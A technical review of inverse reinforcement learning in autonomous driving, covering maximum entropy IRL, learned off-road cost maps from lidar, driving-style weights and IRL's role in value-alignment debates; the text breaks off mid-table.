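# Inverse reinforcement learning in autonomous driving after 2015

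## Inverse reinforcement learning and its early driving demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring from a record of someone's behaviour an objective that would make it sensible. The objective is expressed as a reward, a number for how good a state or an action is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Driving has been a popular test case for IRL since the early 2000s because most adults can demonstrate it but nobody can write down exactly what makes it good. From 2015, researchers began to represent the inferred reward with deep neural networks and fit it to recordings of human driving. Much of the theory they relied on and several of the difficulties already existed by 2010.

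### Where a cost enters a driving system

The classic design of an autonomous vehicle divides the work among four pieces of software. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road and of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, including their speeds. Prediction estimates where those road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the vehicle carries out only the first small part of each plan before a new one replaces it.

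The planner uses the reward to rank the many motions that are physically possible at any moment. The reward usually takes the form of a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Some planners score a finite set of candidate trajectories and choose the one with the lowest cost. Others search over a cost map, a grid around the vehicle that gives each cell a cost of driving through it. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how roboticists used cost maps for off-road driving. The perception system attaches features to each cell, such as colour, slope or the label "rock", and a function turns those features into a single cost. The planner then finds the lowest-cost path to the goal, and the robot drives a short stretch of it, senses more terrain and plans again.

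On Bagnell's account, the cost function in the middle of that chain needed more changes and more engineering effort than any other piece of code. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain why in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, drawing on their work on Crusher, an unmanned off-road vehicle. Somebody has to decide how far Crusher should push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch, then make that decision consistent with every other trade-off among dozens of features. Each attempt needs a test drive or a simulation. Each change to the perception software can mean tuning again, and when the robot drives over something it should have avoided, engineers cannot easily tell whether perception, planning or the cost function was to blame. Silver and his colleagues observed that people drive such terrain well but are bad at articulating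 their preferences while doing so, which is the practical case for IRL.

### Inferring a reward or copying the driver

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. For a car on a motorway, a state might be the current lane and the distance to the nearest vehicle, and an action might be a lane change. A policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. Its value is the average total reward from following it, usually with later rewards discounted. When all the parts of an MDP are known, standard algorithms can compute the best policy.

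IRL infers a reward function from demonstrations instead of starting with a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem this way in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Later work relaxed "optimal" to "roughly optimal", but some such assumption is necessary because without it, behaviour is no evidence about the reward. Even with it, many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all driving is equally good.

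Behaviour cloning does not use a reward function. An engineer collects pairs of situations and human actions, then uses supervised learning to train a function that predicts the action from the situation. Dean Pomerleau did this at Carnegie Mellon in 1989 with a small neural network that mapped coarse camera images to steering angles on a real vehicle. The method is simple and needs no planner. Its known weakness is that small errors carry the car into situations the human never demonstrated, where its errors grow.

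The classic argument for inferring a reward is that rewards are compact and transfer to new situations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that all of reinforcement learning presupposes the reward to be the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Imitation Learning*, a set of Stanford University course notes, gives the example of an expert who shows how to cross a city quickly. A learner that copies the expert's actions memorises a right turn at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. A learner that infers the expert's preference for roads with high speed limits and no stop signs can plan a route anywhere. A reward also transfers when the vehicle changes. If the car is fitted with weaker brakes, the old policy brakes too late, but a planner can use the same penalty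 for collisions to work out the earlier braking point.

A field's presupposition is weak evidence, but Abbeel and Ng also ran a test. They built a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided it into 64 square regions, and put rewards in a few of them. The reward is only 64 numbers, whereas a policy must specify an action for each of 16,384 cells. IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a program that repeated the expert's actions in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The test favored IRL, because Abbeel and Ng supplied the 64 regions as features and their planner had an exact model of how the grid worked. A reward's compactness depends on features that somebody has already chosen, and the reward transfers only to places where those features still capture what matters.

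Inverse reinforcement learning also requires a planner. Bagnell advises learning cost functions and planning with them where possible, and learning policies directly only when planning takes too much computation.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Much of the later driving work builds on the version of IRL introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Each trajectory τ has feature counts f(τ), such as the miles it covers on local roads and the number of left turns it contains. Its reward is a weighted sum of these counts, θ·f(τ), and the task is to find the weights θ.

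Abbeel and Ng had already shown that, if the human's reward is linear in known features, a learner can perform as well as the human by matching the human's average feature counts. Every reward that is linear in those features then gives both the same average score, so the learner doesn't need to identify the human's reward. However, many distributions over trajectories match these counts, and some favour particular routes for no reason in the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out one.

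The formula follows from a short calculation. Maximise the entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to two constraints: the expected feature counts equal the demonstrated ones, and the probabilities sum to one. Attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

Hence log P(τ) equals θ·f(τ) plus a constant, and

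P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

Z is the partition function, the sum that normalizes exponentiated rewards into probabilities. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.72. A clumsy demonstration has a low but nonzero probability, so the model can still learn from demonstrations that contain a few human mistakes.

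Fitting means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ·f_demo − log Z(θ), where f_demo is their average feature count. The derivative of log Z(θ) works out as Σ P(τ) f(τ), which is the feature count that the model itself expects. The gradient is therefore

demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts.

If humans change lanes less often than the model expects, the weight on lane changes goes down. At the optimum the two counts agree.

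In a small example of one step, a car comes up behind a slow lorry and can overtake, follow, or brake to a halt. The features are progress and the number of lane changes, with initial weights of 1 and 0, so the three rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The partition function is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11. Suppose the human driver followed the lorry.

| Trajectory | Progress | Lane changes | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability | Probability after one step |
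|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Follow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Brake to a halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The model's expected progress is 1.58 and its expected number of lane changes is 1.33, while the driver's values are 1 and 0. The gradient is therefore −0.58 for progress and −1.33 for lane changes. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.71 and −0.67, and the probability of following doubles. Braking to a halt also becomes more likely, because the lower weight on progress reduces the disadvantage of stopping. Later steps correct this once the model's expected progress falls below the driver's.

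The partition function is easy to compute for three trajectories, but on a real road network the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, making it impractical to list them all. Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming instead. A backward pass from the possible end states computes a local partition function for each state and action, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass from the start then computes the expected visit frequency of each state under the model, which is enough to calculate the gradient. The method works when there are few enough states to sweep through repeatedly.

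### What the early systems did

Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiment in a simulator they wrote. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic around it, and its five actions were to steer into one of three lanes or to drive off the road to the left or right. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which meant avoiding collisions and preferring the right-hand lane, and "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible.

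Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the human outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is small. Using 15 hand-made features (five for lateral position, ten for the distance to the nearest car in the lane), it produced policies that resembled each style after 30 rounds. The nice policy hardly ever collided, and the nasty one collided slightly more often than the human demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng picked the final policies by inspection. Because they had no true reward to compare against, they could judge the result only by feature counts and by eye.

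The learned weights mostly look sensible. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. For a fifth style, in which the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, it came out slightly positive, even though that driver was not trying to hit anyone. The policy still matched the demonstration, as the theory guarantees, but that guarantee does not extend to the weights.

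In 2008 Abbeel and Ng, together with Dmitri Dolgov and Sebastian Thrun, applied apprenticeship learning to a robotic car navigating a parking lot. They used demonstrations to set the trade-offs among the planner's seven existing cost terms. Just five demonstrations per driving style were enough, but because there were only seven numbers to fit, the result is weak evidence about larger problems.

The most extensive physical tests happened off-road. Nathan Ratliff, Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich had introduced maximum margin planning in 2006. It looks for costs under which the demonstrated path is cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that widens as the alternative departs further from the demonstration, with some slack for imperfect teachers. The demonstrations shaped behaviour in a visible way: in that first paper, according to the project account *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*,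 examples of "stealthy" off-road driving trained the planner to find paths through covered, heavily vegetated ground. A later algorithm in the same line, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), reaches its cost function in steps that Bagnell sets out plainly:

1. Give all terrain the same cost and run the planner, which returns a straight line to the goal.
2. Compare that plan with the path the human drove. Where the plan goes and the human did not, record the features of the terrain with a target of +1, to raise its cost. Where the human went and the plan does not, record them with a target of −1. Leave places on both paths alone.
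3. Train an ordinary regression model on these examples, add its output to the logarithm of the cost function, and plan again.

In Bagnell's cartoon example, the second plan runs over a rock, and further rounds correct it. The procedure is closely related to the maximum entropy gradient. Both compare the human's path with the model's, but LEARCH uses only the single best plan, while maximum entropy IRL averages over all possible paths. Finding one optimal plan takes much less computation than averaging over every path, which helps explain why LEARCH could work with the planners that field robots already used.

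In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) used this approach to turn overhead imagery into cost maps and validated it over more than 300 kilometres of autonomous driving through natural terrain. In *Learning to search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) also tested the same framework on legged walking and grasping. By 2010, Silver and colleagues were also learning costs from Crusher's onboard sensors. These are the strongest early results because the robot acted on the costs it had learned.

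Ziebart and colleagues collected the largest set of demonstrations, GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. Each segment had 22 features for road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The model learned one set of weights for all the drivers. It did not steer a car but predicted the route of a withheld trip from its origin and destination.

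| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL performs modestly better than predicting the fastest route, and about one percentage point better than its nearest IRL rival, which assigns probabilities action by action. If three routes are equally good and two begin with the same turn, the action-by-action model splits the probability at the first junction, giving the lone route 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy IRL compares whole routes and gives each a third. This kind of model also yields probabilities, and *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), from the same group, used taxi data to predict a driver's next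 turn and the destination of a trip still under way.

To speed up training in the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues computed the partition function only over a fixed class of reasonably good paths. Later driving methods that score a limited set of candidate trajectories restrict the computation in a similar way.

Together, the four lines of work fall far short of city driving. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) point out that the early methods mostly expressed the reward as a weighted sum of hand-selected features, and replace that sum with a neural network. Their criticism applies more to the highway and taxi work than to Crusher, whose costs were already non-linear by 2008, although engineers still designed its perception features.

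The early demonstrations also lacked realistic traffic. Rocks and bushes do not react to a vehicle, the taxi model contained no other cars, and the only dense traffic was in a simulator where the car could not change speed. A 2016 paper, *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, attributed the limitation to computation, arguing that most IRL methods, including deep ones, worked only in state spaces too small to describe real driving because each round of learning requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

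### From driving costs to human values

IRL gained a second, more ambitious audience in the 2010s among people worried about how to give powerful AI systems the right objectives. Its most prominent advocate there was Russell, who had posed the IRL problem with Ng. In *AI: The Story So Far*, a set of lecture slides, he proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, that the robot should start out uncertain what those values are, and that human behaviour is the best source of information about them. IRL was the means of learning values from behaviour, and the slides describe it as having "algorithms and theorems already in place". He repeated the three ideas at a conference in January 2017, in slides that again introduced IRL under the heading of value alignment. Russell (2017) called the learned function a "succinct explanation" of what the other agent is doing.

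Driving was one motivation for IRL research. An essay published by Edge, a website for writing by scientists, argued that household robots and autonomous cars will have to share many human values, and suggested IRL as one way to achieve this. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) linked driving to IRL with an anecdote from the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh, who had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects, but their list of goals was incomplete.

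The robot demonstrations played only a small part in this argument. Russell's slides rely on algorithms and theorems and mention neither Crusher nor simulated highway driving. Others did use the demonstrations to promote the method, sometimes describing them generously. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, 2016), a university course presentation of Abbeel and Ng's paper, lists "simulated highway driving" among the real-world control problems that apprenticeship learning had solved for the first time.

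The theorems are too narrow to support the ambition. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only performance on features the designer has listed in advance, and it assumes that the demonstrator's reward depends on those features, at least approximately. Russell saw part of the difficulty, and his slides describe humans as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, among other things. His remedy was cooperative IRL, a two-player game that gives the human a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to ask. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute raised a different objection. She wrote that ethical notions such as kindness are highly complex and dependent on context, and that machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts.

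Abbeel and Ng had noted the same obstacle in 2004, in a footnote about motorway driving. They suggested that the true reward people maximise when driving is perhaps their "personal happiness", but in practice nobody knows how to write happiness as a function of the state of the road.

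## Learning cost maps from lidar with deep networks

In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues at Oxford replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can learn the features along with the reward. They tested the algorithm only on toy grids. Within a year, the group had fitted it to lidar recordings from a small vehicle, and much of the later work on learned cost maps for wheeled vehicles builds on it.

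### One training update, step by step

The input is a grid around the vehicle in which each cell holds a few numbers, such as the average height of the lidar points in it. A fully convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over every part of the grid, outputs a grid of the same size with one reward per cell. Flipping the sign of the rewards gives a cost map. The model of the human is still maximum entropy IRL. Each training example consists of a sensor grid and the path a human drove across it, and each update has five steps.

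1. Run the network on the sensor grid to get a reward r(s) for every cell s.
2. Solve the planning problem for those rewards by value iteration. Set the value V to zero at the goal and to minus infinity everywhere else. Then sweep over all cells s and moves a, computing Q(s,a) = r(s) + V(s′), where s′ is the cell that the move leads to, and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum running over moves. Once the values settle, the probability of making move a in cell s is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
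3. Put a probability of one on the start cell and push it forward through those move probabilities, one step at a time, until it has drained into the goal. Adding up the probability that passes through each cell gives the expected visits, E[μ].
4. Count the human's own visits to each cell, μ_D, and subtract the expected ones.
5. Send the difference back through the network by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight contributed to an output, and adjust the weights θ.

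In symbols, with L for the log-probability of the demonstrations,

∂L/∂θ = (μ_D − E[μ]) · ∂r/∂θ

The first factor comes from maximum entropy IRL and the second from ordinary deep learning. If the network is a single linear layer, the formula reduces to the earlier gradient of demonstrated minus expected feature counts. The logarithm in step 2 makes V(s) the log of the partition function over all paths from s to the goal.

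Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of a path and the untrained network gives its cells an ordinary reward. Many of the model's paths run through the bollard, while the human steers around it. The difference is negative on the bollard and positive beside it, so the update lowers the reward of the bollard's cells and raises the reward of the cells the human used. Because the network applies the same filters everywhere, the update also changes the reward of every other place with a similar pattern of lidar heights.

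The human's visits stay fixed during training, but the expected visits, E[μ], depend on the whole cost map, because raising the cost of one cell diverts paths through other cells. The planner therefore has to run again after each change to the weights to recompute E[μ].

The Oxford driving study used a 25 by 25 metre grid of 0.25-metre cells, 10,000 in total. A 15-metre path crosses about 60 cells, and with four possible moves per cell there are roughly 10³⁶ sequences of moves. Value iteration avoids listing every sequence, but it needs at least 60 sweeps over the grid because values spread from the goal by only one cell per sweep. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, used a grid of the same size and settled on 150 sweeps, followed by 120 steps of propagation. They timed the Oxford version of these two stages at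 about 0.43 seconds per training example, so one pass through 25,000 examples would take about three hours of planning.

Wulfmeier and colleagues knew the true reward on the toy grids of 32 by 32 cells, so they could measure how much reward a planner lost by using the inferred one. One of the two tests, Binaryworld, colours each cell red or blue at random. A cell earns a positive reward if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue and a negative one if exactly five are. No single cell's colour predicts the reward well, so a weighted sum of colours fails, but the network recovered the pattern even though 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. On Binaryworld, the network also needed fewer demonstrations than a method based on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique whose computation grows with the amount of data, but it needed more on the other test, Objectworld.

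Both tests initially gave the network useful features. When the researchers replaced these with only the positions of the coloured objects, the network needed more demonstrations but converged towards the same performance. This was the most relevant finding for driving, because recording demonstrations is easier than designing good features.

### Golf-cart driving in Milton Keynes

Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016), in *Watch This*, moved from toy grids to recordings of human driving. The fullest account of the experiments is a chapter of Wulfmeier's 2018 thesis, *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation*. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified electric golf cart more than 120 km around the English town of Milton Keynes. The cart carried two lidar scanners, and a stereo camera tracked its position. The researchers cut the drives into over 25,000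 trajectories, each 12 to 15 metres long. Neighbouring trajectories overlap by 50 to 60%, so they provide less independent evidence than 25,000 separate trajectories would. Without overlap, 120 km would yield only 8,000 to 10,000.

The cart drove on pedestrian walkways and cycle lanes, although the titles and text refer to urban driving. The model handled only static obstacles and did not account for speed. It was also given the start and goal of each path, which makes a human's route much easier to predict.

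Each cell of the input grid held the mean height of its lidar points, the variance of their height, and whether the cell was visible in any scan. The hand-made cost map used for comparison treated cells with high variance as obstacles and widened them by the radius of the smallest circle that would enclose the cart. It also treated unseen cells as impassable.

The researchers tried three networks. The standard one is a plain stack of convolutions. The pooling network adds a layer that keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The researchers reasoned that an obstacle should affect the cells around it regardless of its exact position. Pooling also helps because lidar points thin out with distance, making the same object look different near and far. However, it discards exact positions. The multi-scale network runs a branch with pooling alongside one without and combines their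 outputs.

| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 0.441 | 0 |
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 0.471 | 0 |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0 |

The negative log-likelihood measures how improbable the human's path is under the model, and the modified Hausdorff distance measures how far paths sampled from the model lie from the human's. Lower is better for both. All three networks beat the hand-made map on both measures, which is unsurprising because they were trained to maximise the likelihood of human paths and the hand-made map was not designed for this.

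The error rates come from a different test. There is no true cost map of Milton Keynes to compare against, and the driven paths show only where the cart can go, because the drivers avoided collisions. The researchers therefore inspected the lidar points and camera images and drew artificial collision trajectories, as many as there were real ones in the test. They then set a cost threshold, above which a path counts as blocked, low enough to block every collision trajectory. The false-negative rate is the share of real, drivable paths that this threshold also blocks.

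The networks had no false positives because of how the researchers chose the threshold. According to Wulfmeier, getting false positives below 5% was easy, but removing the last few raised the false negatives considerably. A few difficult collision trajectories can therefore determine the result, and they led the pooling network to reject every drivable path. The standard network did slightly worse than the hand-made map, although it predicted human paths better. Only the multi-scale network did better than the hand-made map, reducing the share of wrongly rejected paths from 44% to 21%.

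The network's advantage over the hand-made map was larger when the sensors were slightly misaligned. The researchers introduced an error in the pitch angle of one lidar. An error of as little as one degree can create false obstacles because points on flat ground appear at different heights, and the effect grows with distance from the cart. Under this miscalibration, the hand-made map rejected 97.1% of drivable paths and the multi-scale network rejected 52.5%. Wulfmeier explains that the network learns to separate the false obstacles from real ones. This seems to require training on miscalibrated data, whereas the hand-made map's fixed rule was not adjusted for the error. Even so, an engineer would have to notice the fault before retuning the rule, while the learning method needs only recordings from the vehicle as it is.

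All of these scores are open-loop results computed from recordings, so they don't show how the cart would behave if a planner used the learned map to drive it.

### Blurred costs and a hand-made starting point

The learned maps were noisy, with blurred costs around obstacles and artefacts further away, because few cells contribute to the gradient. In image segmentation, a network labels every pixel and learns from the error at each one. In IRL, the error μ_D − E[μ] is zero in any cell that neither the human nor the planner visits. Most of a 10,000-cell grid is unvisited, because both travel along a narrow strip between the start and the goal. The network's prediction for a hedge ten metres to the side therefore depends on how closely the hedge's lidar pattern resembles something on that strip.

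Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, fixed this by first training the network to reproduce a handcrafted cost map, the kind that IRL was supposed to replace. This gives a training error for every cell and needs no human labelling, because a program can generate the map from the lidar data. They then continued training with IRL. Stopping early and using a low learning rate kept this second stage from overwriting what the network had learned in the first.

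They also shortened the trajectories to about 10 metres and normalised the inputs, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. On the new data, the negative log-likelihood was 56.4 for the hand-made map, 47.5 for IRL alone and 46.8 for IRL with pretraining. The Hausdorff distance fell from 0.286 to 0.218 and then to 0.182. Pretraining improved the likelihood only slightly. It helped more in distinguishing passable trajectories from collisions, where IRL alone had too often accepted impassable ground. With pretraining, the network rejected impassable ground almost as well as the hand-made map did, while accepting many more of the paths that people had driven.

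Some examples show why combining pretraining with IRL works. The hand-made rule is based on the range of heights within a cell. This range can exceed the rule's limit on a gentle slope, or in an underpass, where the lidar hits both the floor and the ceiling. It can stay within the limit on a flight of stairs, which no wheeled vehicle can use. The rule also widened bollards so much that the gaps between them closed, and it could not tell grass from a footpath. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' examples, the pretrained network recognises slopes as passable and stairs as impassable, and draws sharper edges around obstacles than the network trained by IRL alone.

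Every learned map also showed high costs beginning about 13 metres from the cart, whatever was there, because the demonstrations were about that long. During training, the planner's paths sometimes went beyond that distance and the human drivers' paths never did, so the gradient raised the cost there. Wulfmeier and colleagues present this as a safety feature, since the chosen length of the demonstrations determines how far out the vehicle relies on its sensors. The inferred cost beyond that distance reflects how someone divided the data rather than what drivers want.

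The 2017 journal version, *Large-scale cost function learning for path planning using deep inverse reinforcement learning*, combined the driving study with the pretraining. It presented IRL as a way to learn a cost map from scratch and also to refine a hand-made one, particularly for stairs, slopes and underpasses that rarely appear in demonstrations. *Watch This* had claimed that the method bypassed the manual design of cost maps and features, but the journal version claimed more modestly that it bypassed the manual design of "parts of the pipeline".

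The method could not handle moving traffic, because the planner in the training loop uses only the sensor reading from the start of each trajectory. If a cyclist has moved ten metres by the time the cart arrives, the cost map still shows the cyclist in the original cells. In a 2019 summary of the thesis, Wulfmeier named this as the method's main shortcoming and proposed predicting a sequence of cost maps from a sequence of sensor readings.

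### The longer life of cost maps off road

Learned cost maps of this kind have lasted longer off road than on roads, at least in published research. Off-road work runs from Crusher to papers from autumn 2026, some of which still use maximum entropy IRL. On roads, the idea survived mainly in altered forms, such as Uber's cost volumes, which hold a separate map for each future moment and are used to rank candidate trajectories. The difference makes sense given the Oxford results. Off road, trees and ditches don't move, so one map can last for the whole plan, and there are no lane markings or traffic rules to guide the planner. It is also harder to write a rule for whether a vehicle can push through a patch of grass than for whether it may cross a solid line.

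Researchers first had to account for the vehicle's motion. The Oxford planner treated the cart as a point that could step to a neighbouring cell in any direction, but a real vehicle has a speed and a limited turning circle. Adding these to the state multiplies the number of states the planner must process. *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), from Yamaha and Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this by leaving the planner unchanged and feeding the vehicle's motion to the network instead. One part of the network extracts terrain features from lidar heights and colours. A second part combines them with the vehicle's velocity and the curvature of its path over the past five seconds, and outputs the reward. The cost map therefore changes with the vehicle's motion. The model predicts that a vehicle approaching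 a junction may turn if it is moving slowly, but will probably go straight on if it is moving fast.

The study's data covered about 30 km of driving in an all-terrain vehicle by more than five people, and the task was to predict where the vehicle would go next.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.35 | 25.62 |
| Deep IRL without motion | 1.33 | 25.46 |
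| Behaviour cloning | 0.87 | 10.54 |
| Kalman filter (extrapolates motion, ignores terrain) | – | 9.12 |
| Deep IRL with motion | 0.69 | 6.71 |

Deep IRL without motion did barely better than chance and much worse than behaviour cloning. This counts less against the Oxford method than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues did not fix a goal for the planner, so a model without motion data knew neither the destination nor the direction of travel. The result does suggest that the Milton Keynes scores depended heavily on knowing where the driver was headed. The Kalman filter came second on distance, ahead of behaviour cloning, probably because many of the recorded paths were nearly straight.

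Zhu and colleagues at Peking University added the vehicle's heading to the planner's states. Using eight headings turned 10,000 cells into 80,000 states. To keep the computation manageable, they expressed value iteration as convolutions, which run quickly on a graphics processor. Planning and propagation took 0.91 seconds per example, about twice as long as without headings. Sampled paths came closer to the demonstrations in all four experiments, and on ordinary roads the Hausdorff distance fell from 6.9 to 4.3.

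The other three experiments concerned pits in the road. In one, the demonstrations were real drives that avoided the pits. For the other two, the researchers drew artificial paths over real scenes, as if a sturdier vehicle had driven there. In one set of paths it crossed pits when they blocked the way, and in the other it crossed every pit. The networks trained on avoidance gave the pits a high cost, and those trained on crossing gave them a lower cost than flat road. A learned cost therefore depends on the vehicle and driver as well as the terrain. If the vehicle gets weaker suspension, the old demonstrations are misleading. This dependence limits the transfer between vehicles that early advocates of IRL had hoped for.

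Unlike these studies, *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), by Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, used the learned map to drive a vehicle. The team replaced value iteration with a sampling planner that simulates 2,048 trajectories with a simple vehicle model, gives more weight to those with lower cost, and repeats this ten times. They computed the expected visits by counting the cells that the weighted trajectories crossed. Each example took 0.3 seconds, and the paths obeyed the vehicle's steering limits. Lee, Isele and colleagues had built a similar planner for highway traffic in 2022. Theirs included a time dimension for moving cars and a rule that pulls the cost of unvisited places towards zero.

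Triest and colleagues worried that a network could be confidently wrong on terrain it had rarely seen, so they trained 16 networks and compared their predictions. For each cell they computed the conditional value at risk, an average over one tail of the 16 predicted costs. A setting of 0.9 averages only the highest costs, so a cell gets a high cost even if only a few networks predict one. A setting of −0.9 averages only the lowest, and 0 gives the mean of all 16.

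The road test followed a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh over slopes and through tall grass, with GPS waypoints every 50 metres and a speed limit of 3.5 metres per second. The safety driver intervened if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or missed a waypoint by more than four metres. The driver intervened seven times with a conventional map, which marks tall objects as obstacles. With the learned maps, the driver intervened four times at the cautious setting, three times at the neutral one and four times at the bold one. The vehicle went around moderately tall grass at the cautious setting and drove through it at the bold one.

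The difference between three interventions and seven is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because each setting appears to have been tested for only one lap. The counts are too small to rank the learned maps against one another. The driving test is still better evidence than agreement with recordings, because only the cost map in the vehicle changed and the planner's decisions affected the situations it faced later.

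The same study's results cast doubt on whether the depth of the network mattered. The modified Hausdorff distance from human paths was 3.22 for the conventional map, 1.85 for a linear cost and 1.79 for the best deep network. Almost all of the improvement came from learning a cost, even a linear one, from 12 well-chosen lidar features per cell. The deep networks' outputs did differ from one another enough for the risk setting to change the costs, which it hardly did with the linear models. An hour of driving was enough to train the deep networks, whereas data collection in Milton Keynes took a year.

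Later work extended the range and speed of the approach. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) learns long-range cost maps from satellite images, lidar and expert demonstrations, passing gradients to the network through a version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses 1,130 km of driven GPS tracks from 299 areas and does not need gradients through the planner. On a real robot, its planner produced routes within 5.5% of the length of a human's.

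Triest and colleagues suggested that the cost of terrain should depend on speed. *TravSUITE* (2026) partly addresses this by learning a second map from the expert's driving, which gives the highest safe speed for each cell. Its cost map still comes from maximum entropy IRL, but to save computation, training compares the expert's path with a single optimised path, as LEARCH did.

Human driving is no longer the only source of off-road costs, and some alternatives do not infer a reward. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Traversability Costmap for Autonomous Off-road Navigation*, used inertial sensors, which measure how a vehicle moves as it crosses the ground. *DGT-Map* (2026) defines cost as the disturbance that terrain causes to a given vehicle travelling in a given direction. Such measurements do not depend on a driver behaving sensibly, but they cover only ground that the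 vehicle has touched. *Learning Autonomy* (2025) argues more broadly that methods trained on human driving capture the contact between tyre and terrain but often miss the higher-level reasoning that difficult ground requires.

*TADPO* (2026) uses no cost map. Its policy goes directly from camera images to control and was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with guidance from a teacher. Without further training, it drove a full-scale off-road vehicle fast.

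## Learning individual driving styles as feature weights

A driver's style is mostly a matter of how the car moves, such as how hard it brakes, how close it gets to the car ahead and how soon it pulls out to overtake. A cost map assigns costs to places, so it captures little of this. While the Oxford group was replacing the weighted sum of features with a network, other researchers kept the sum and used it to describe individual drivers. An engineer chooses a few features, typically speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), headway to the vehicle in front and position in the lane. IRL then infers one weight per feature. With about ten weights to fit, a minute or so of driving can be enough, and an engineer can interpret the weights directly.

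### Two drivers behind the same slow car

Suppose a driver on a motorway wants to travel at 30 metres per second but catches up with a slower car. The driver has three plans to choose from, each described by two features. The first is the speed lost, in metres per second. The second is the risk from the car ahead, computed as e^(−h), where h is the time in seconds the driver's car would need to close the gap at its current speed. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses the same formula for risk.

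Driver A's reward falls by 0.5 for each metre per second of speed lost and by 4 for each unit of risk, while Driver B's falls by 0.2 and 12 respectively. Maximum entropy IRL turns these rewards into probabilities.

| Plan | Speed lost | Headway | Risk | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
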